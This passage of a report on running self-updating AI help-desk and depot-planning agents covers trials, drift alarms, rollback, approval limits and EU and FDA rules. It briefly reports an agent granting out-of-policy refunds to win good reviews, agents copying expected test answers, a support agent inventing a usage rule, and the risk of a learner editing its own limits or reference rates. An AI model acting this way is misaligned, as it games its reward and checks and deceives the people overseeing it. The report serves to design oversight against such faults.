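A company that releases frequent small updates can at least test the updating process as a whole. It could keep a random 5% of customers on an old version for several months and compare them with customers who get every update. The trial would show whether continued retraining does better than leaving the system alone, which Alibaba's results left open. The old version would still need to receive urgent corrections and changes to company rules, or the trial would mostly measure the harm done by outdated information.

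Intercom decided this was impractical for a feature that proposes additions and edits to clients' help articles, based on conversations Fin failed to resolve. In *A Causal Inference Approach to Measuring the Impact of Improved RAG Content*, Parfenov (2025) explains that Intercom would have had to maintain a second version of each client's knowledge base that received critical updates but not the proposed ones. The clients' employees would also have had to handle the extra conversations Fin failed to resolve during the trial.

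Parfenov instead paired each conversation that used a changed article with a similar one that did not. Across about 1,000 clients, the changes raised the share of resolved conversations by an estimated 1.23 percentage points in the first month. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because conversations in which Fin found a relevant new article may have been easier to resolve anyway. The published figures also don't fully agree. For the client with the most affected conversations, a gain of 9.87 points on 32% of conversations should raise the overall rate by about 3.2 points, but the reported increase is 1.61.

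Timing is another problem because later conversations were more likely to use changed articles and may also have benefited from other improvements to Fin. Parfenov describes a correction that estimates how the resolution rate changed over time in conversations that didn't use the new material. The correction removes the effect of another improvement only to the extent that the improvement also helped those conversations.

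## Monitoring, stopping and undoing an update

An update can pass its trial and still do harm later, because customers, products and company rules change. Some updates also go live without a full trial. A company therefore has to keep measuring the live version and decide in advance what will stop a faulty version, what will take over its work and how to restore the old version.

### What to watch

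| What to watch | Help desk | Depot | When the figures arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Topics of conversations, failed order lookups | Orders, stock records, road closures | At once |
| Actions | Refunds, refusals, hand-offs | Crates ordered, jobs given to each van | At once |
| Results | Ratings, solved cases | Late deliveries, hours without stock | Within a day or so |
| Late results | Repeat contacts, chargebacks | Spoiled stock, lost customers | After days or months |

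An agent's actions give the earliest warning, but they are hard to interpret without its inputs. If a courier loses a truckload of parcels, a help desk agent will issue more refunds even though it is working properly. The conversation topics would show why, because more customers would be writing about missing parcels.

An update's early results can be misleading. If an update makes the agent refuse refunds that customers are entitled to, the help desk appears to save money until customers complain to their banks and the banks take the payments back from the shop weeks later. Another version may be live by the time these chargebacks arrive, so the help desk has to store a version number with every conversation and count each chargeback against the version that handled the case.

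Monitoring also has to compare conversations of the same age. Suppose that with both the old and the new version, 10% of customers write again about the same problem within a week, spread evenly over the seven days. Three days after a release, the new version's conversations are on average a day and a half old, so only about 2% of them have led to a repeat contact. Compared with the old version's full-week rate of 10%, the new version would look almost five times as good, even though the two perform equally well.

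A serious fault in a small group of conversations can barely change an overall figure. If 100 of the daily conversations are about broken mugs and an update raises refunds for them from 8 to 50 a day, the overall refund rate rises only from 8.0% to 8.42%. A separate count of mug refunds would reveal the fault on the first day.

Sudden improvements are also worth investigating. *MOSS* (2026) presents software that checks the quality of search results and recommendations every four hours. It raises an alert if the quality score jumps by 2 points, because such a jump is more likely to come from faulty data than from a real improvement. At the help desk, a refund rate that halved overnight would probably mean the refund tool had stopped working.

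### Why the reference must stay fixed

The help desk needs a normal refund rate to compare today's rate with. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of how to detect changes in online retail data, uses two kinds of reference: the immediate past, which moves forward with the data, and a fixed set of records from before the change. A moving reference is convenient, but slow damage becomes part of the reference and is then harder to detect.

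The software in *MOSS* catches some slow declines by warning when the average score for the last 7 days is at least 1 point below the average for the last 30. But a steady decline lowers both averages. If the score fell by half a point a week, the averages would stay about 0.8 points apart, so this warning would not trigger even after ten weeks and a loss of 5 points.

The help desk could miss a slow rise in the same way. If its refund rate rose by 0.01 percentage points a day, each day's rate would be only about 0.15 points above the average of the previous 30 days, much less than the rate normally varies from day to day. After a year the rate would be almost 11.7%, and the help desk would be paying an extra $7,300 a day.

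A fixed reference can go out of date. If the company shortens its return period, fewer customers qualify for a refund and the normal refund rate should fall. Someone at the company should then set a new reference, write down the reason and keep the old one. The self-improving system should not be able to change the reference itself, since it could then make any decline in performance look normal.

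### The cumulative-sum alarm

The simplest alarm sounds on any day when the refund rate exceeds a limit. The help desk's rate is normally 8.0%, with a daily standard deviation of 0.5 points. Chance alone would account for about 0.27 points, and the rest comes from things like promotions and bad weather. A limit of 9.5%, three standard deviations above normal, rarely gives a false alarm, but it can take a long time to detect a small fault.

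A cumulative-sum alarm instead adds up the excess from day to day:

S = max(0, previous S + today's rate − normal rate − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from adding up. Because S can't fall below zero, a run of good days can't offset a later rise. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, explains that k is usually half the rise the user wants to detect quickly. The help desk wants to detect a rise of 0.5 points, so its k is 0.25. The alarm sounds when S exceeds 2.5.

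Suppose an update that goes live on Monday morning raises the refund rate to an average of 8.75%. The help desk then pays 75 extra refunds a day, at a cost of $1,500. S grows by an average of 8.75 − 8.0 − 0.25 = 0.5 a day, so it passes 2.5 on about the sixth day. The week might look like this:

| Day | Refund rate | Added to S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8.9% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Tuesday | 8.4% | 0.15 | 0.80 |
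| Wednesday | 9.1% | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Thursday | 8.7% | 0.45 | 2.10 |
| Friday | 8.6% | 0.35 | 2.45 |
| Saturday | 8.8% | 0.55 | 3.00 (alarm) |

An alarm set at the single-day limit of 9.5% would not have gone off that week. With an average rate of 8.75%, only about one day in fifteen exceeds that limit, so the fault would go undetected for an average of fifteen days and cost about $22,500, compared with $9,000 by Saturday evening.

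The sum also helps show when the fault began and how large it is. S was last at zero on Sunday, so Monday's update is the most likely cause. The textbook chapter's estimate of the new rate is the normal rate, plus k, plus S divided by the number of days since S was last zero. Here that gives 8.0 + 0.25 + 3.00/6 = 8.75%, though real data would rarely fit so neatly.

How long each alarm takes on average depends on the size of the fault. In the following table, the waiting times come from the chapter, except those for 8.75%, which follow from the same assumptions:

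| Refund rate after the fault | Extra cost per day | Cumulative sum | Single-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.25% | $500 | 38 days | 155 days |
| 8.5% | $1,000 | 10.4 days | 43.9 days |
| 8.75% | $1,500 | 5.7 days | 15 days |
| 9% | $2,000 | 4.0 days | 6.3 days |
| 10% | $4,000 | 2.0 days | 1.2 days |

The single-day limit is faster only for large faults, so companies often run both alarms. Even with the cumulative sum, the smallest fault in the table costs the most before the alarm sounds, at $19,000 compared with $8,000 for the largest.

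The help desk should not use the estimated shift to force the rate back to normal, as factory software often does with a machine's output. An agent that refused customers until the rate returned to 8% would turn away some who deserved a refund, and the fault would still be there.

### False alarms and seasons

With these settings, a sum that tracks only rises gives a false alarm about once every 930 days on average, compared with about 740 days for the single-day limit. Adding a second sum to track drops would cut the 930 days to 465. Actual intervals vary widely around these averages. In an example from SigmaXL, which sells statistical software, the average interval is about 370 days, but half of the false alarms come within 255.

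Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. If the help desk tracked 20 unrelated measures this way, it would get a false alarm about every six or seven weeks, which may be tolerable. With 200, it would get one every four or five days, and employees would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A larger k or a higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but small faults then take longer to detect.

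The calculation assumes that each day's variation is independent of the previous day's, which is seldom quite true. A faulty batch of mugs, for example, can raise refunds for a whole week. Regular patterns are easier to handle. If the normal rate is 8.6% on Mondays and 7.9% on other days, the help desk can subtract the normal rate for that day from the observed rate.

Seasons cause the same problem on a larger scale. If unwanted Christmas presents raise the normal rate to 8.5% in January, the alarm will sound after about ten days, even though nothing is wrong with the agent. The help desk could use last January's rate as the reference if the agent was working properly then and the company was selling similar products.

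Comparing the new version with the old one, which 5% of customers would keep as suggested earlier, would give a better check, because a seasonal rise affects both versions. But that 5% has only 500 conversations a day, so the help desk would need about three weeks to reliably detect a difference of 0.75 points. The comparison can help explain an alarm, but the help desk would still need the alarm because the group is so small.

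An alarm can also fail to sound when it should. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) tested three standard methods for detecting changes in data, one of them based on a cumulative sum, as triggers for updating a forecast of cloud-computing workloads. With all three, the forecasts were no more accurate than those of a model that was never updated. Updating the model every eighth step worked better. The help desk can test its own alarm by adding 0.75 points to the refund rates of ordinary past weeks and counting the days until the alarm sounds.

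### Automatic limits

Six days is far too long for a severe fault. If conversations arrive evenly round the clock, the help desk handles about 417 an hour and pays about 33 refunds. Suppose its payment software allows at most 60 refunds an hour and sends further requests to employees. An agent that refunded everyone would reach this cap in about nine minutes, after paying $1,200. Busy hours need a higher cap, which the help desk can calculate from past records.

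The same cap wouldn't stop the fault that began on Monday, because a refund rate of 8.75% produces only about 36 refunds an hour. Lowering the cap wouldn't help much, since the payment software has no way to distinguish the 75 extra refunds from the other 800. The cumulative sum is there to catch small, persistent faults like this one, and the cap is for sudden, expensive ones.

The limit has to be in software that neither the agent nor an update can change. That software should also alert a person when the agent reaches the limit, because the agent may be right to go beyond it. A cap on orders reduced costs in the simulated supply chains described earlier, but a depot with a cap of 120 crates would run short every day if demand rose to 150.

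### Falling back and finding the cause

On Saturday evening, S is 3.00. The help desk first stops all further updates, to keep the system from learning from the faulty week and to preserve the evidence. It then switches to the last good version without waiting for proof, because a real fault costs $1,500 for every day of delay, while a false alarm only means losing the benefit of the update for a few days. The choice is harder when the update also closed a security hole, because going back would reopen it.

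If no earlier version is safe, the company can limit what the agent does, for instance by letting it answer questions while employees decide on refunds. Keeta could also move conversations from its own model to GPT-5.4, as long as it still uses both.

The help desk then has to find the cause. It can replay the week's cases with both versions up to the refund decision, and have employees read the cases where the two disagree. This is faster than reading a random sample of refunds, because only about 9 in every 100 are extra refunds due to the fault. The fault may also lie in a tool or in the company rules, so someone has to sort the cases by cause, as CARE does before training.

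Suppose the employees find that Monday's update made three changes. It stored a note that refunds satisfy customers whose parcels are late, made the agent read such notes before the company rules, and changed the refund tool to require a reason code for every refund. The first two changes together explain the extra refunds.

After the switch, the help desk needs to know quickly whether it has worked. The textbook chapter describes a "head start" for this purpose, in which S begins at half the threshold instead of zero. At the help desk, S would start at 1.25, so if the rate were still 8.75%, the alarm would sound again after about three days instead of six. If the rate stays high under the old version, the update was probably not the cause, or not the only one. A head start also makes false alarms slightly more frequent, shortening the average interval between them from 465 days to 430 in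 the chapter's example.

### Restoring the parts together

The help desk has to undo all three changes together. If it restored only the old instructions, the agent would call the new refund tool without a reason code, and every refund would fail. If it left the new note in memory, the agent might still follow it. The agent's weights, memory, settings and code should therefore share one version number.

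Rolling back an update should not roll back company rules. Jiang and colleagues point out that Keeta may revise its rules at any time, even while a version is serving customers. If the help desk had shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 on Wednesday, a rollback to Sunday's rules would restore the 30 days. The old version has to work under the new rule, so the company should test it briefly in simulation before returning it to service.

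Records of the outside world must stay current too. A depot that goes back to last week's planner still needs today's stock figures. With last week's figures, the planner would order crates that have already arrived.

Memory is often the hardest part to restore. *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that agents typically store memories by adding new entries or overwriting old ones, which makes returning to an earlier state difficult. It proposes saving dated snapshots of the whole memory, which a person can restore by version number or by describing the state they want. The version number is safer in an emergency, because a description might match the wrong snapshot.

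A snapshot from Sunday also lacks everything correct the agent has learned since. At the rate ByteDance's Vigil collects knowledge entries, an agent would gain more than 5,000 in six days. A company in that position could restore the old snapshot immediately and put back the newer entries after checking them.

### Keeping the faulty week out of later learning

The restored version is safe only until the next update. The faulty week left records of about 60,000 conversations, including some 450 refunds that the old version would not have paid. Many of the customers who got those refunds probably left good ratings. If the system learns from these records, it may relearn the behavior that the help desk has just removed.

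The help desk should therefore quarantine the records, which means keeping them but not letting the system learn from them. It still needs them to trace affected customers and to write test cases for later candidates. The quarantine must also cover everything the system derived from the records, such as notes, training examples and the normal refund rate. If the help desk recalculated that rate from 30 days that included the six faulty days, it would get 8.15% instead of 8.0%, and the alarm would become less sensitive.

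A company can't rely on the agent to clean up its own memory instead. The written warning and the correction tool that Xie and colleagues tested helped even less in MemEvoBench's tool-use tasks than in its questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, 90.2% of results on the third task were unsafe without these defences and 90.4% with them. Several other models improved, but only by about 5 to 13 percentage points.

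Some records from a faulty period are useful. The agent's refund decisions did not affect when couriers delivered parcels that week, so the company can still learn from those delivery times. Keeping such records matters most for rare events. If a snowstorm hit in a week when the depot's ordering software was faulty, discarding the whole week's records would also remove the planner's best evidence on delays.

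### What a company can only compensate for

The rollback does not recover the $9,000 the help desk has paid in extra refunds, and asking customers to return $20 each would probably not be worth the work and lost goodwill. The opposite error takes more work to fix. If the update had wrongly refused 450 refunds, the help desk would still owe that money and would have to find the customers, which it can do only if it has kept records of refusals as well as payments.

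A chatbot's promises can bind the company too. An article published by Hitachi cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for misleading advice from its chatbot. Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot corrects its later answers, but customers may already have relied on the faulty ones. After a rollback, the help desk should search the conversations from the faulty week for promises and decide which it will honour.

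The depot's vans may already be on the road when a planner turns out to be faulty. Calling them back could make more deliveries late than letting them finish their routes. The earlier planner, once restored, might also assign a parcel that is already on one van to another, unless it has a list of what each van is carrying.

A company can correct its orders gradually. If the faulty planner ordered 120 crates a day instead of 100 for six days, the depot has 120 crates too many. Ordering none the next day and 80 the day after would clear the surplus fastest, but the supplier would have a day without work. Ordering 90 crates a day for twelve days would be easier on the supplier, as long as the goods don't spoil.

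### Whether enough staff remain

A plan to hand the agent's conversations to employees is realistic only if the company has enough employees. Suppose a conversation takes an employee 12 minutes, so one person handles 40 in an eight-hour day. If the agent normally hands off 1,000 of the 10,000 daily conversations, the help desk needs 25 employees a day. Handling all 10,000 would take 250 employees.

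With shifts round the clock, about eight of the 25 people are on duty at any time, and together they finish about 42 conversations an hour. If all 417 hourly conversations suddenly went to them, the expected wait would exceed a quarter of an hour within two minutes.

This could soon be a legal problem as well. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, businesses must try to connect customers in California with a person within 15 minutes or call them back. A company that has replaced most of its staff with an agent could find it hard to comply when the agent fails.

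A partial fallback, in which only refund requests go to employees, is more practical. If 1,200 customers a day ask for a refund, the help desk needs about 30 additional people instead of 225. It could borrow them from other departments or an outside contractor, but they would need access to the order system and recent practice applying the company's rules. The help desk can test this by switching off the agent's refund tool for an hour on a quiet day.

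### Knight Capital in August 2012

The case of Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, shows how a partial release and a hasty rollback can make each other worse. Knight's software did not learn from its records, so the case is about how companies change software, not about self-improvement. The main source is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

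Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. On July 27, 2012, its technicians began installing new code on the program's eight servers, a few at a time. They missed one server, and no second person checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the marker in customers' orders that had once activated the old function.

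On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth server, the marker activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had warnings and limits, but neither stopped the orders. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it. Senior employees saw the position growing on a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits.

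Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still carried the marker, so the old function started on those servers too. The old code had been harmless the week before but was unsafe with the new orders. Restoring the old version of one part of a system while the rest stays new can therefore be worse than doing nothing.

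The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. It also criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier mistakes. In October 2011, a trading desk had used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

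A help desk can easily apply the same check. Software can confirm after every release and rollback that all servers run the same version. Counting refunds separately for each server would also reveal one that behaves differently.

### Recent cases

There seems to be no independently documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a named company had to withdraw a harmful update that its support or logistics system had made to itself. The closest account is of a customer-service agent that approved a refund outside company policy, which Todd retells in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* from a CNBC report that attributes it to IBM. The customer left a good review, and the agent went on approving such refunds to get more good reviews, reportedly for weeks. This closely resembles the service agent that Shao and colleagues describe, whose memory linked refunds with good feedback, but the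 account omits the company's name and whether the agent had changed its memory, instructions or weights.

Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* recounts a manufacturing case from the same CNBC report, in which a drinks maker's system did not recognise cans with holiday labels and produced too many. Here too the company is unnamed, and a system with fixed rules could have made the same mistake. A check on inputs might have caught the error, since the number of unrecognised cans would have jumped when the labels changed.

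As far as published accounts show, better-known failures in customer support don't involve learning. CMSWire reports that the AI support agent of Cursor, which makes programming software, told customers they could use only one device per subscription, and some cancelled over this invented rule.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Companies have little reason to publish them, and a company without a fixed reference may never notice that a slow decline came from its own updates.

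## Who approves an update and who answers for it

A rollback rarely undoes the damage a faulty update has already done, so a company has to decide in advance which updates need a person's approval. It also has to know what it will be responsible for if an update harms a customer or a driver.

### Sorting updates by what they can cost

How much care an update needs depends equally on the daily loss a fault would cause, how long the harm would take to show, and how much of it a rollback would repair. Even with the cumulative-sum alarm described earlier, a small fault can do the help desk more harm than a large one because it takes weeks to detect.

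| Update | Possible loss | Delay before harm shows | What a rollback can't repair | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded reply | Small, unless the new words promise something | Hours or days | Promises already made | Software, within limits |
| New help article | $1,000 a day if it wrongly promises $20 to 50 customers | Days, often until someone objects | Customers' reliance on it | Software if it only restates an approved rule, otherwise an employee |
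| Looser refund rule | $2,000 a day at a refund rate of 9% | About four days | Refunds already paid | The manager responsible for refunds |
| Less van slack | $3,000 on one day in ten | Weeks | Late deliveries | A planner, after a test against past arrival times |
| Rewritten dispatch code | A day's deliveries for all 12 vans | Minutes for a crash, months for a rare fault | Vans sent the wrong way | A programmer and the depot manager, before a staged release |

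An update may belong in a different approval category than its appearance suggests. Suppose an update changes "We're sorry your parcel is late" to "We're sorry, and we'll make this right." This looks like a simple rewording, but if more customers then ask for refunds and the agent grants them, it has the same effect as loosening the refund rule. Replaying old conversations would not reveal this, because the customers in them never read the new sentence. The help desk would have to test the wording in simulation and count the refunds.

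A small change to a number can also carry a large risk. Cutting each van's slack by 5 minutes instead of 25 saves one van-hour a day, or $40. If the vans only just meet customers' booked time slots, a 30-minute delay could still make 30 deliveries late, at an average cost of $300 a day. The depot can't know whether a 5-minute cut is safe until it compares the shorter schedule with past arrival times.

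### Letting updates go live unattended

The limit on what an update can change without a person's approval should apply to the total change since a person last approved a version, because small updates add up. Suppose the help desk lets an update go live without approval if it adds no more than 5 refunds a day, worth $100 in total. After a year of weekly updates, all within the limit, it could be paying 260 extra refunds a day, worth $5,200.

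Even then, the help desk couldn't measure whether an update stays within the limit. Five refunds in 10,000 conversations is a change of 0.05 percentage points. By the earlier formula for trials, detecting it would take about 4.6 million conversations per version, or two and a half years of the help desk's entire traffic.

A better approach is to keep unattended updates away from refund decisions. One component decides whether to pay, and only a person can change it. Another writes the reply, and the system may improve that one by itself. Software can then reject any reply that mentions an amount, deadline or promise that the first component did not supply. This stops new wording from changing who qualifies for a refund, though it can still lead more customers to ask for one.

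The same separation works for help articles. Software could publish an article without an employee's approval if every statement in it comes from a company rule that an employee has already approved, and the article links to that rule. An article based on what one employee told one customer would have to wait for approval. At the depot, a new travel time estimate could go live without approval if it falls within a fixed range around the old one, but new dispatch code would need approval first.

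### Limits the learner must not be able to edit

A limit only works if the software that proposes updates can't change it. For the two examples, that software should have no permission to edit:

- the company rules, the cap on refunds per hour and the maximum load of a van;
- the test cases, their expected answers and the release gate;
- the normal refund rate and the settings of the alarms;
- the logs and the stored versions needed for a rollback;
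- the list of updates that may go live unattended, and the switch that stops them.

The last item is easy to overlook. A system that could edit the list could get around the refund limit by classifying a refund change as a reworded reply.

Telling the agent not to touch these files is too weak, since the agent might ignore the instruction or a later update might remove it. The software that writes updates should run under an account that can read the company rules but not edit them. That account should have no access to the expected answers, which some of Wahi's agents copied when they could open files.

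Protecting a rule's text also does not guarantee that the agent follows the rule. The agent could leave the refund rules untouched but store a note that managers usually waive the photo check. So the payment software has to check the action itself, for example by refusing to pay for a broken mug unless the order record contains a photo.

People still need to change these limits, for instance when the return period gets shorter. Each change is a consequential update, so it should get the second check that nobody made when Knight Capital installed its new code.

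### What a human approver can catch

An employee may know things the system has no record of, such as a sale that starts on Friday or a strike at the courier company. An employee can also reject an update that scores well but treats customers unfairly. Jiang and colleagues describe releasing a new model at Keeta as a consequential action that an accountable owner approves, and they keep the previous version as a fallback.

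But the person who approves a release at Keeta has to judge it by its test results rather than by reviewing the individual changes, because nobody can read the combined effect of hundreds of repairs in the model's weights. The approver therefore can't catch a fault that the tests don't measure.

Reviewers also run out of time. If an employee needed two minutes to check each knowledge entry that ByteDance's Vigil collects, one day's entries would take 30 hours, or nearly four full-time jobs. One full-time reviewer would have about 30 seconds per entry, too little to look up whether it is true.

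Approval can also become a habit. If 2% of updates are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time and may never hear about the harmful ones. The EU's AI Act calls the tendency to rely too much on a system's output "automation bias". Article 14 requires companies to enable the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of it, but awareness doesn't give a reviewer more time or better evidence.

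Even careful reviewers make mistakes. Airbnb's support staff noted what knowledge its software lacked, and reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes written during the conversation but only 63.9% of those written afterwards. Reading a proposed change may not help much either. Six of the changes in Wahi's experiments looked acceptable as text and proved harmful only when software ran the test cases.

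Finding the cause of a failure is another obstacle. Riley reports a survey by Kore.ai in which 79% of companies had reversed an AI agent's action and 70% had experienced a failure their teams could not trace. Kore.ai sells software for this problem, so it has an interest in high figures. The survey also covered agents' actions, not updates, but a reviewer who doesn't know what caused a failure can hardly judge whether an update fixes it.

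A company can help reviewers judge an update by showing them the cases that the old and new versions decide differently, not just the changed text. Reviewers could decide some of these cases themselves before seeing what either version did. An unreviewed update should wait, even if the queue grows, because if updates went live automatically after a deadline, some would be approved only because the company lacked the staff to review them.

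The company can also measure how often its reviewers miss harmful updates by occasionally submitting one it knows to be harmful and blocking its release. It needs a fair number of these tests, because even a reviewer who caught all of 20 planted updates could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### An airline answers for its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

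In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

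A company that lets its agent rewrite its own answers should expect to be held responsible for them, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's answers. The decision did not depend on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada provided no information about. The airline had to pay even though an employee had told Moffatt that it would update the chatbot.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company failed to take reasonable care. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but did not say how much testing would have been enough. A company with records of its tests and approvals would at least have evidence of care. The tribunal also did not decide whether contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its terms without submitting them. The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

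### When assigning work counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, and requirements for accuracy and robustness. A stand-alone system generally counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a fixed list. Handling ordinary refunds for shoppers is not on the list, so these duties would not normally apply to the help desk. Other parts of the Act may still apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that providers of systems that generate text must mark that text in a machine-readable format, and that systems on the market before August 2, 2026 have until December 2, 2026 to comply.

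The depot's system is more likely to count as high-risk, because the list includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes systems that assign work using punctuality, ratings or the rate at which workers accept jobs, but generally excludes those that use distance to the delivery address, availability or a required permit. The guidelines give the example of a scheduler that ranks workers by such punctuality or acceptance records and gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked. Software that suggests busy areas to couriers is not high-risk if they can ignore the suggestions without being penalised or having it recorded.

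A planner that learns could cross this line without anyone deciding it should. Suppose the depot's planner assigns each delivery to the nearest van, and an update adds the van's number to its data because this improves predictions of arrival times. If each driver always uses the same van, the number identifies the driver, and the planner has begun to assign work by individual speed. The depot can prevent this by withholding van numbers from the learning software, or by checking whether a candidate update's assignments change when two drivers swap vans.

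Having a person approve each assignment would not take the system off the list. According to the European Commission's guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, although it can help show that the system only does a minor preparatory task. Splitting the software wouldn't take it off the list either. If one program scores drivers and another uses the scores to assign jobs, the guidelines treat the two as one system.

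These guidelines are a draft. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, they will remain non-binding even in their final form, but national authorities are likely to follow them closely.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for systems on this list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Companies that already use such a system may have longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period under Article 111, which ends if the system's design changes significantly. A company that updates its planner every week would have to show that none of the updates, alone or together, amounted to such a change.

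### When an update creates a new system in law

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A depot that commissions its own dispatch software can therefore be a provider, even if a vendor writes all the code.

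A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

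Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed those changes in advance. The Omnibus amended parts of Article 43, but *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written after lawmakers had agreed on the Omnibus, still treats this exemption as part of the framework.

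For the depot, re-estimating travel times every week by a documented method would probably qualify for the exemption. Adding driver ratings to the planner would not, unless the original assessment had covered them. Schnurr identifies harder cases, such as retraining on newer data of the same kind, which may shift results between groups of people, or a vendor replacing the underlying language model. A provider can avoid some reassessments by defining the range of future changes broadly, but must then show at the start that the whole range is safe.

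Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose two drivers are equally fast, but one has a lucky first week, so the planner gives that driver the short city routes and the other the long rural ones. After a month, the records show a large difference in deliveries per hour, created by the planner's route assignments. Comparing each driver only with others on the same routes would remove much of this error.

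The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, so calling a live trial research doesn't exempt it. Schnurr points to a separate regulated procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems. A company planning a switchback trial at a depot that affects how real drivers get work would have to check whether it needs that procedure.

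### Couriers' right to a human decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives more specific rights to people who get their work through digital platforms, including self-employed couriers. Many food-delivery companies are such platforms, but a depot that employs its own drivers usually would not be. Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026, so a company needs to check the national text in each country where it has couriers.

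Under Article 10, a person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a courier's account. Platforms also need enough trained staff with the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects these employees from being dismissed or otherwise punished for doing so. That protection addresses a weakness of ordinary approval, where an employee who often blocks updates may fear being seen as an obstacle.

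Article 11 gives couriers the right to an explanation and a review of automated decisions. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform has to correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation. To explain a decision made by an earlier version of the system, the platform needs a record of which version made it and what information that version used.

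The directive also affects how quickly a platform can release updates. Platforms have to inform couriers before making changes that affect working conditions or the organisation of work. An update that changes who gets which jobs could therefore require notice, even if the system wrote the update overnight. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. A system updated weekly would go through about 104 versions in that time, so the legal minimum is too infrequent to be a company's only check.

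Customers have fewer such rights. California's 15-minute rule for reaching a person covers leaving an automated conversation, not the decision itself. But an update that makes the agent ask three more questions before a hand-off could improve its resolution rate and still put the company in breach of the rule. The release gate's separate minimum conditions should therefore include the time between a customer's request for a person and the connection.

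### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Since a 2022 change in US law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. Any change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

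The FDA's guidance on AI software divides such a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, including the results a change must achieve before it can go into the device. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

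The depot could write a similar plan for the number of days over which its planner averages demand:

| Part of the plan | The depot's version |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | The average may cover any period from 10 to 30 days |
| Testing and release | Replay a year of demand, with estimates for sold-out days; reject a change that increases missed sales; change the setting at most once a month; keep the old setting |
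| Expected effects | With deliveries after two days, the variance of orders is 1.14 to 1.48 times that of demand; longer averages react more slowly |

The figures in the last row come from the earlier formula for the bullwhip effect, so the depot can assess the whole range before the planner chooses a value. A four-day average, which would raise the ratio to 2.5, is outside the plan, so a person would have to approve it.

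The plan also needs to state the conditions under which it is valid. If the supplier took four days instead of two, a ten-day average would produce a ratio of 2.12, well above the approved range, even though the planner had changed nothing. The depot should then suspend the plan and reassess it.

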